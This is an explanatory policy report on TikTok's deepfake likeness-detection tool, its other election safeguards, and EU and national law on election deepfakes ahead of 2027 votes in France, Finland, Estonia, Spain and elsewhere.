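Spain will hold local elections, and many regional ones, on 23 May 2027. These will be a harder test of access to the tool than a national election, because Spain elects more than 60,000 local councillors, most of them unknown outside their own towns.

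### A dozen candidates or several thousand

The number of candidates may matter as much as the date. Twelve people stood in France's 2022 presidential election. If a similar number stand in 2027, TikTok's staff could contact each campaign and help it enrol within a week or two. France will not have a final list of candidates until March, but the serious contenders will be obvious well before then.

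Finland, where about 2,400 people stood for 200 seats in 2023, votes on the same day as France's first round. TikTok would need a much larger effort to give that many candidates the same personal help. Estonia, which votes six weeks earlier, had more than 900 candidates in 2023. TikTok could reasonably start with party leaders, who are the most likely targets of a fake that misleads the whole country. But they are also the candidates most likely to hear about a deepfake without the tool, because they have press officers and large followings.

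TikTok could therefore truthfully announce before the French vote that every presidential candidate had access to the tool, while most people standing for office in Europe that spring did not. To judge the rollout, outsiders would need to know what share of candidates in each country had enrolled.

### TikTok's other election measures

Most of TikTok's election work doesn't require anyone to enroll in the tool, so it can begin before the tool is available in a country. That work can also deal with some fakes that a face search misses.

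For the 2024 European Parliament elections, TikTok set up an in-app election centre for each member state, with information on how and when to vote. Users could reach it from searches and from notices on election videos. A similar centre would help voters check a fake like the Irish withdrawal video, because they could look up whether the election was still on and who was standing. It would not help them check an invented confession to bribery, and it would help only people suspicious enough to tap the link.

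TikTok pays outside fact-checkers to check doubtful claims, then decides itself what to do with the video. Fact-checkers can check a false claim that a candidate has withdrawn with one phone call to the campaign. A recording of a supposedly private conversation takes much longer, as in Slovakia, because they may have only the speakers' denials and some technical signs of manipulation as evidence.

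AFP, the main source for news of the launch, is one of these paid partners and does business with TikTok in the field it was reporting on. It disclosed the payments at the end of the story that CP24 carried. That story also mentions TikTok's cuts to moderation jobs, so it doesn't read like a favour to the company, and there is no particular reason to doubt its facts. But many of the other launch stories repeat AFP's account and shouldn't count as independent confirmation of it. Phelippeaux's report is a useful second source, although he too was covering an event to which TikTok had invited the press.

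TikTok has banned paid political adverts since 2019, and the ban extends to paying creators for political posts. Fidesz's allies paid to show AI videos to millions of Hungarians on Facebook, and the ban should prevent a party from doing the same on TikTok. In a report that apparently covers early 2024, filed under the EU's disinformation code, TikTok said it also had a separate advertising policy on synthetic and manipulated media.

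The ban can't stop a party from posting the same deepfake as an ordinary video. It is also hard to enforce when a campaign pays a creator outside TikTok, such as by bank transfer, because TikTok sees only a person talking enthusiastically about a candidate. This was part of the problem in Romania.

TikTok treats the accounts of politicians, parties and governments as a separate category. These accounts generally can't buy adverts, earn money through TikTok's creator programmes or ask for campaign donations on the platform. They can also apply for a verification badge, which helps voters tell a minister's real account from an imitation. The badge is less useful when a deepfake appears on an account that doesn't pretend to be the minister's, such as one named "Daily Politics Clips".

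TikTok already has a category for political and governmental accounts, and it may also use it to decide who gets Likeness Detection. If it does, a candidate whose account TikTok still treats as an ordinary user's would need to get that corrected first.

TikTok also looks for **covert influence networks**, which are groups of accounts that work together while hiding who runs them. Investigators can use evidence such as shared technical details, creation dates and posting patterns, so they don't need a victim or a matching face. It therefore suits the Polish and Hungarian campaigns, which used invented speakers, much better than Likeness Detection does. But it can be slow, as the two-month delay in Hungary showed.

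It is hard to tell how much this work achieves. TikTok (2024) reported removing over 2,600 pieces of content under its civic and election rules around the 2024 European Parliament elections, or fewer than 100 per member state on average. TikTok may have removed far more election content under other rules, such as those on spam or AI, or it may have missed a lot. The figure doesn't include either kind of content, and it doesn't show how many of the removed items were deepfakes.

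### Who is left out

Panamericana Televisión gives one of the broadest descriptions of who can enrol: politicians, public figures, verified creators and accounts with many followers. Several kinds of people a forger might imitate during an election still don't fit that description well.

Local candidates are the largest group, and it is unclear whether "politician" includes someone who has never held office. The press also offers less protection to a first-time candidate for a town council. If a deepfake shows a party leader insulting pensioners, national newspapers will check it within hours, but a similar fake of a council candidate might reach 3,000 people in a town of 10,000 without any journalist noticing.

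Activists have much the same problem. The leader of a campaign against a new motorway may be well known in one valley but have only 800 followers. A deepfake showing her accepting money from a foreign government could damage a local referendum or a party that supports her, yet she holds no office and may not count as a public figure.

A forger can also use the likenesses of election officials to mislead voters directly. For example, a fake video could show the head of an electoral commission announcing that polling stations will close three hours early. Even if the commission's account qualifies for the tool, the head may have no personal account to enrol. TikTok could close this gap with little effort, since each country has few senior election officials.

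Journalists are another omission. The Slovak recording imitated a reporter, and the Irish bulletin imitated a television presenter whose authority made the false news more believable. YouTube explicitly included journalists in its March pilot. On TikTok, a presenter with a large following could presumably enrol as a creator, but a newspaper reporter with no account might be unable to.

If the tool requires an account, it may not cover politicians who stay off TikTok. Their absence also makes a forger's job slightly easier, because viewers can't compare a suspicious video with the politician's own TikTok posts.

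TikTok has a reason to limit access at first, because every new user needs an identity check and may send reports that a person has to review. Opening the tool to everyone would also give more people a way to harass satirists. But candidates for public office are easy to identify, because electoral authorities publish lists of them. For elections, admitting everyone on those lists would be a better rule than selecting users by follower count.

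### Reaching parties and electoral authorities

Eligible candidates need to know about the tool before they can use it. TikTok presented it to journalists in London, and the accounts by CP24, Kitson and Panamericana Televisión don't mention accompanying briefings for parties, parliaments or electoral commissions. Such briefings may still have taken place, since Scapolo's job is to deal with governments about European elections and much of that contact would be private.

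TikTok has an established channel at EU level. In its disinformation code report, it said it takes part in a working group on elections, which belongs to a task force of companies and other organisations that signed the code. Such a group can help platforms and researchers exchange warnings during a campaign, but it is less suited to telling 2,400 Finnish candidates that they can enrol.

Parties and electoral authorities could do that much better. A party already collects its candidates' contact details and could enrol the most exposed ones in an afternoon. An electoral commission could add a page about the likeness tools on TikTok and YouTube to the documents it sends people who register to stand. Estonia's would have to do so very soon, because candidates register in January. A commission might reasonably hesitate to recommend that every candidate give face data to a company whose data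 transfers are still before Ireland's regulator, but it could describe the tool and its risks without recommending it.

### France prepares for April

On 19 November, the day of TikTok's forum, the French media regulator Arcom announced its own plans for online video in the presidential election. The largest creators who discuss politics will have to follow rules on political balance similar to those for television and radio, according to 24matins' *Présidentielle 2027, les créateurs de contenus soumis au pluralisme* (2026). Arcom will check only their video content and can impose sanctions. The article names HugoDécrypte, a popular news creator, and the interviewer Guillaume Pley as examples.

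Channels that host candidates must first give them fair exposure and later equal exposure (Loupia, 2026, *Présidentielle 2027*). In French broadcasting, fair exposure broadly reflects a candidate's support and activity, so a front-runner can receive more time than a minor candidate, while equal exposure gives both the same time. Arcom will apply the rules only to channels that regularly cover the election and carry weight in public debate.

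It isn't clear how far this applies to TikTok. Loupia describes large YouTube channels, while 24matins refers more generally to major video creators, many of whom post on both platforms. If Arcom looks only at YouTube, a creator could host every candidate equally there but fill a TikTok account with clips of only one of them.

Euronews' *Présidentielle* (2026) reports that the authorities want to reduce the risk of foreign interference and avoid a repeat of Romania's annulled election. Balance rules for well-known creators seem poorly suited to that aim, because covert campaigners can use anonymous accounts or pay many smaller creators who each fall below Arcom's threshold. The rules might still help indirectly by giving voters more chances to see the real candidates speak at length, which makes an out-of-character deepfake easier to doubt.

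Arcom's president, Martin Ajdari, called creators' treatment of news a new and massive phenomenon and promised to approach it with "pragmatism and humility" (Svoboda, 2026, *Arcom / Présidentielle*). Some people in the industry have sharply criticized the plan as a threat to editorial freedom. *Présidentielle 2027* (Bador-Fritche, 2026) also raises the question of whether Arcom can regulate platforms where algorithms largely decide what people watch. A broadcaster that gives two candidates ten minutes each at the same hour can expect roughly similar audiences for both. On TikTok, one ten-minute interview may reach two million people and the other 40,000, even if the creator treated both candidates identically.

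None of these rules would oblige TikTok to find or remove a deepfake of a French candidate. VIGINUM, the French government agency that watches for foreign digital interference, warned in 2025 that the methods used in Romania could be copied in France. It can expose a network and alert TikTok, but TikTok controls the accounts. If TikTok responds too slowly, French authorities have to rely largely on EU law.

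## What does EU law require of TikTok on election deepfakes?

No EU law requires TikTok to offer likeness detection. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the companies that make AI systems and on the people who use them to create deepfakes. TikTok's duties as a host of users' videos come mainly from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections but leaves most of the methods up to them. Whether a particular deepfake is illegal usually depends on national law, so the same video can be illegal in one member state and legal in another.

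### Marking and disclosure under the AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act sets separate duties for companies that make AI systems and for people who use them. A company that provides an image, video or sound generator must add a machine-readable mark to the output so that others can detect that AI made it. Content Credentials and invisible watermarks both do this. TikTok has this duty for its own AI tools, as Google does for Gemini.

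The other duty applies to "deployers", the people and organisations that use an AI system. A deployer who makes a deepfake must disclose "that the content has been artificially generated or manipulated". Under the Act, a deepfake must resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and look or sound authentic. A cloned voice qualifies. It is less clear whether the young women in the Polish campaign do, because they resembled nobody in particular, but the company whose software produced them would still have to mark the files.

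The EU requirement to label deepfakes, mentioned in AFP's launch story on CP24, doesn't oblige TikTok to label all of them. As Net Influencer points out, the law applies to deployers in general and not to platforms specifically. TikTok doesn't become the deployer of a fake speech because a user uploads it, but it would be one if its own marketing staff made a deepfake for a campaign.

The Act's definition of a deployer also leaves out people who use AI in a "personal non-professional activity". A party's press office therefore has to disclose its deepfakes, but someone who fakes a minister's speech at home for fun may not have to. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a creator who earns a little money from political clips. National authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher, but to enforce the rule against someone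 who sets out to deceive voters from an anonymous account, they first have to find out who runs it.

### What applies now and what was postponed

The rules took effect in stages because the EU amended the AI Act shortly before the main deadline. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses that the law did not change the substance of the transparency duties. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) says it deferred only certain obligations under Article 50 and that most have applied since 2 August.

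| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the output of generators launched since 2 August 2026 | Makers | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark the output of generators already on the market by then | Makers | 2 December 2026 |
| Disclose deepfakes | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Meet the rules for "high-risk" systems, including some biometric ones | Makers and deployers | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |

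EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* gives December 2026 as the deadline for older generators to add machine-readable marks. By the end of the first week of December, that grace period had only just ended. The two Luma files that lacked these marks in September may therefore have come from a system that still had time to comply. If files from such a generator still lack marks in January, its maker will have a much weaker excuse.

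The Commission published guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July and endorsed a voluntary code of practice as an adequate way to comply. Better marking should help TikTok recognise more deepfakes from mainstream software, though not those from programs that add no marks.

The postponement in the last row could affect Likeness Detection. The high-risk category covers some systems that identify people from a distance by comparing them with stored references, and searching uploaded videos for enrolled faces seems similar. A regulator might decide that the tool falls outside the category because its purpose is to find fakes. If the rules cover the tool, they will take effect after every national election due in the EU in 2027 except possibly Italy's.

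### The exception for satire and art

The AI Act has a lighter disclosure rule for "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous" works. Their makers must still disclose that the work contains a deepfake, but in a way "that does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". A satirist could put the notice in the closing credits or the caption so that it doesn't cover the politician's face.

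The word "evidently" narrows this exception considerably. The talking statue in the earlier example is evidently a joke, and may not even count as a deepfake. A serious-looking video of someone confessing to bribery doesn't become evident satire just because its creator calls it satire after a complaint. The exception covers only how to disclose the use of AI, so it doesn't settle whether a video is defamatory or whether TikTok may remove it.

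### The duty to reduce election risks

The DSA sets extra duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as TikTok. At least once a year, they must assess the risks their services create, including negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes". They must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find. Outside auditors check their work, and the platforms later publish the assessments.

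Article 35 lists measures that a platform's response "may include". One is making deepfakes "distinguishable through prominent markings" and giving users an easy way to point them out. The DSA doesn't use the word "deepfake", but describes generated or manipulated images, sound or video that resemble real people or events and falsely appear authentic.

The Commission's election guidelines of March 2024 apply this to campaigns. In its summary of them, the Commission recommends "clearly labelling content generated by AI (such as deepfakes)". It also recommends that platforms adapt their rules to such content and enforce them. The guidelines are not binding, but a platform that takes different measures must be able to show the Commission that they work equally well.

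Neither text mentions searching for the faces of enrolled politicians. The DSA also forbids authorities from imposing a general obligation on platforms to monitor everything users post. TikTok may still search voluntarily and present Likeness Detection as one of its measures against election risks. It could also drop the tool if it could show that its other measures were enough.

It is unclear how much credit the European Commission would give TikTok for the tool. In a separate case about TikTok's addictive design, the Commission took the preliminary view that the app's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. It also doubted that parental controls worked well, because they "require additional time and skills from parents". Politicians who use Likeness Detection face similar demands, since they have to enrol, pass an identity check and sort through the alerts.

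The comparison is somewhat unfair to TikTok, because the Commission's objections in the design case were to features that TikTok had built and could switch off. Deepfakes are made by forgers, and only the politician may know whether a recording is genuine. Still, an opt-in tool with a handful of users would be weak evidence that TikTok had reduced a risk to a whole election.

### Notices, reasons and appeals

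The DSA's other relevant duties concern individual videos. TikTok must let anyone report content as illegal. A notice should contain the video's exact address, the reasons it is illegal, the sender's name and email address, and a statement of good faith. TikTok must decide on the notice in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", tell the sender the outcome and disclose whether it used automation.

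TikTok is generally not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about. It can lose that protection if it fails to act promptly on a notice that would let a careful company recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

These rules apply to illegal content, and a lie in a video is not automatically illegal. TikTok has not said whether it treats a report from the Likeness Detection dashboard as a DSA notice or only as a complaint under its own rules. Until it does, a politician who believes a deepfake breaks the law should also use TikTok's form for reporting illegal content.

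If TikTok removes or restricts a video, it must give the creator its reasons. Both the creator and the person who reported it then have six months to complain to TikTok free of charge, and qualified staff must supervise the decision. Either can also go to an independent dispute body, which normally has 90 days to decide but can't impose a binding solution. They can still go to court.

These rights can help a satirist who wants a video restored, but they are almost no help to a candidate who finds a fake on the Friday before a Sunday vote. The DSA sets no fixed number of hours for deciding on an ordinary notice. US law sets a deadline for one kind of deepfake. Platforms in the US must have a process for removing intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's report, according to Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*.

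The DSA requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. This offers some protection against officials who report every joke about themselves. TikTok would be sensible to apply the same principle to the dashboard.

In other preliminary findings, the Commission accused Meta of failing to give users simple ways to report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram, according to the Romanian regulator ANCOM. The finding against TikTok in that announcement concerned researchers' access to data. This is weak evidence that TikTok's reporting form is adequate, but it doesn't show that the company handles reports of deepfakes well. Poor access for researchers makes that harder to check.

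### The case over Romania's election

The Commission's most important election case against TikTok has little to do with deepfakes. On 17 December 2024, eleven days after Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election, the Commission opened formal proceedings, the EU's third investigation of TikTok under the DSA. The Commission suspected that TikTok had failed to "assess and mitigate systemic risks" linked to elections, as Fortune (2024) reported.

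According to the press release, republished as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, the proceedings cover TikTok's recommendation system, which coordinated or automated accounts may have manipulated, and its handling of political adverts and paid political content. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen cited "serious indications that foreign actors interfered" by using TikTok. The allegations are about TikTok's precautions, so the Commission could find a breach without proving that the campaign changed anyone's vote.

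Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in October 2026 that the case began with classified documents from the Romanian authorities, who reported massive disinformation campaigns amplified partly by bots. Hodea (2026) reports in *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* that the Commission first asked TikTok for information because it could not open a case on accusations alone.

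TikTok gave part of its answer in an April 2025 report, saying it had removed six covert influence networks aimed at Romanians during 2024 and, since late October of that year, more than 5,500 pieces of election content that broke its misinformation rules. Like TikTok's other removal figures, these don't measure how much it missed. The company has since taken steps to detect and label political accounts better, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026).

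In February 2026, Commission spokesperson Regnier called TikTok "extremely cooperative" with the EU's probe on the Romanian election (Reuters, *TikTok extremely cooperative with EU's probe on Romania election, Commission spokesperson says*, 2026). Cooperation may reduce a fine or help TikTok and the Commission agree on changes, but it doesn't mean that TikTok complied with the law in 2024.

The case was still open in October 2026, with no finding of guilt, and the Commission does not appear to have announced a decision since. The Commission has gone further in other cases, accusing TikTok on 6 November of breaking EU rules through the "rabbit hole" effect, in which recommendations draw users deeper into similar content (Sîrbu, 2026, *UE acuză TikTok că încalcă regulile europene cu efectul „vizuină de iepure”*).

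The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the DSA. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. Actual fines can be much lower. The first, against X in December 2025, was €120 million. The Commission can also close a case without a fine by accepting binding commitments from the company.

Two Romanian members of the European Parliament, Vlad Voiculescu and Dan Barna, called the Commission's "slowness of reaction" a danger to democracy. They have a point, since France may well elect its next president before anyone knows whether TikTok's precautions in 2024 were lawful. But a rushed decision about a foreign influence campaign could be overturned in court. *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024) described this tension early on, contrasting the slow work of analysing risks and setting standards with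 the politically charged rush to respond after a crisis.

Regnier said that other European elections could supply further evidence of how platforms behave, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). If the delay keeps the case open until next spring, that evidence could include TikTok's conduct during the French campaign.

### Denmark's bill

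A likeness right would let people object to a realistic imitation of themselves made without their consent, whether or not it harmed their reputation. Denmark's plan for such a right is the best known, though foreign coverage has sometimes made it sound like existing law.

The Danish government and six other parties agreed in June 2025 to amend the copyright act, according to the Danish Ministry of Culture. The amendment would protect everyone against realistic digital imitations of personal characteristics, such as appearance and voice, and add a second protection for artists' performances. Denmark submitted a draft to the European Commission, which sent comments on 3 February 2026 (IP Helpdesk, 2026). The draft was supposed to take effect that July, but no law was in place by then.

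Culture minister Zenia Stampe introduced the current bill on 8 October 2026 and hopes it can take effect at the new year. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that she wants platforms to remove illegal imitations quickly. Parliament does not appear to have passed the bill by early December, so it does not yet give Danish politicians any rights.

The earlier draft required consent for sharing an imitation of a person until 50 years after their death, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service. Lindahl explains that it provided for court-ordered removal and damages but no criminal penalties. It also covered foreign nationals. The October bill may differ on some of these details.

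Denmark's deepfake bill would keep satire, parody and political or social criticism legal unless they amount to misinformation that poses serious dangers to others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The think tank Justitia objects that Danish law doesn't clearly define "misinformation", which could leave satirists unsure of what they may do, according to a parliamentary question published by the Folketinget, Denmark's parliament. In the same question, the government was also asked whether it had documented any case in which a deepfake had threatened Danish democracy.

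Stampe's experience shows how hard it is to decide what counts as satire. Someone turned a picture from her profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. She told reporters that she found such videos very intrusive even if the word "satire" appeared at the end. Under her bill, the courts would decide whether something is satire or only uses it as an excuse. The courts are probably the right place for that decision, but TikTok's reviewers would have to guess before a court ruled.

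Another Folketinget question cites law professor Bernt Hugenholtz's criticism that Denmark chose the wrong legal framework by using copyright. It points to the apparent paradox that copyright traditionally helps people license and sell creative work, while this law is supposed to stop imitations from spreading. A separate personality right would avoid that problem, but platforms already know how to process copyright complaints.

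### Other countries' laws

Cyprus has moved faster than Denmark. In March 2026, its parliament added a right against deepfake imitations to the country's copyright law, using the AI Act's definition of a deepfake, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*.

France and Italy, which both have major votes in 2027, treat some deepfakes as crimes. France punishes people who publish an AI-generated imitation of someone's image or words without consent, unless it is obviously artificial or expressly identified as such. In 2025, Italy made it a crime to cause someone unjust harm by spreading deceptive AI-altered images, video or voices without that person's consent. A clear AI label may therefore protect a creator from punishment in France, but the Danish bill would still require consent.

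France also has an emergency procedure for elections. In the three months or so before a national vote, a candidate can ask a judge to stop the spread of false claims that could distort the result, if the spread is deliberate, massive, and artificial or automated. The judge has 48 hours to rule. The procedure would work better against a fake withdrawal announcement pushed by a network of bots than against a single deepfake that ordinary users share because they believe it.

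### What a likeness right changes for a politician

A Danish member of parliament might find an AI video in which she praises a rival's housing plan. The video does her reputation no obvious harm. Without a likeness right, her lawyer has to look for another law that it breaks, and TikTok can reasonably answer that the illegality isn't clear. Under the Danish bill, she could tell TikTok that the video realistically imitates her without her consent. According to EPRS, the draft was meant to give people a legal basis for using the DSA's procedures.

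The table applies the rules to that video and the three invented ones from the discussion of TikTok's guidelines. The last two columns are judgements about likely outcomes, and the Danish column assumes that parliament passes the bill with the exceptions described above.

| AI video of a politician | Must a deployer disclose it under the AI Act? | Illegal without a likeness right? | Illegal under the Danish bill? |
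|---|---|---|---|
| Polite praise for a rival's plan | Yes | Often unclear | Yes, without consent |
| Call to vote for a rival party | Yes | Possibly, under election or personality law | Yes, without consent |
| Talking marble statue | Probably not | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Realistic confession to bribery, with an AI label | Yes, and the label may be enough | Probably, as defamation | Yes, unless it qualifies as satire |

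A likeness right helps most in the first two rows, where the only clear problem is that the politician never said the words. It helps less with the confession if the creator claims satire. Assessing that claim might take a detailed legal examination, which the DSA doesn't require of TikTok, and TikTok could leave the video up until a court decides.

The right would also make matches from Likeness Detection more useful. The tool can show a politician where her face appears, and she knows whether she consented, which is most of the information a notice needs. She could send the same kind of notice about a cloned voice, although the tool probably wouldn't find it.

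The Danish agreement would apply only in Denmark, so TikTok could comply by blocking a video there and leaving it up elsewhere. That would nearly be enough for a Danish politician, because most of her voters live in Denmark. The Greek member of parliament could perhaps use the Danish law too, if the final version covers foreigners, but her voters in Athens would still see the video.
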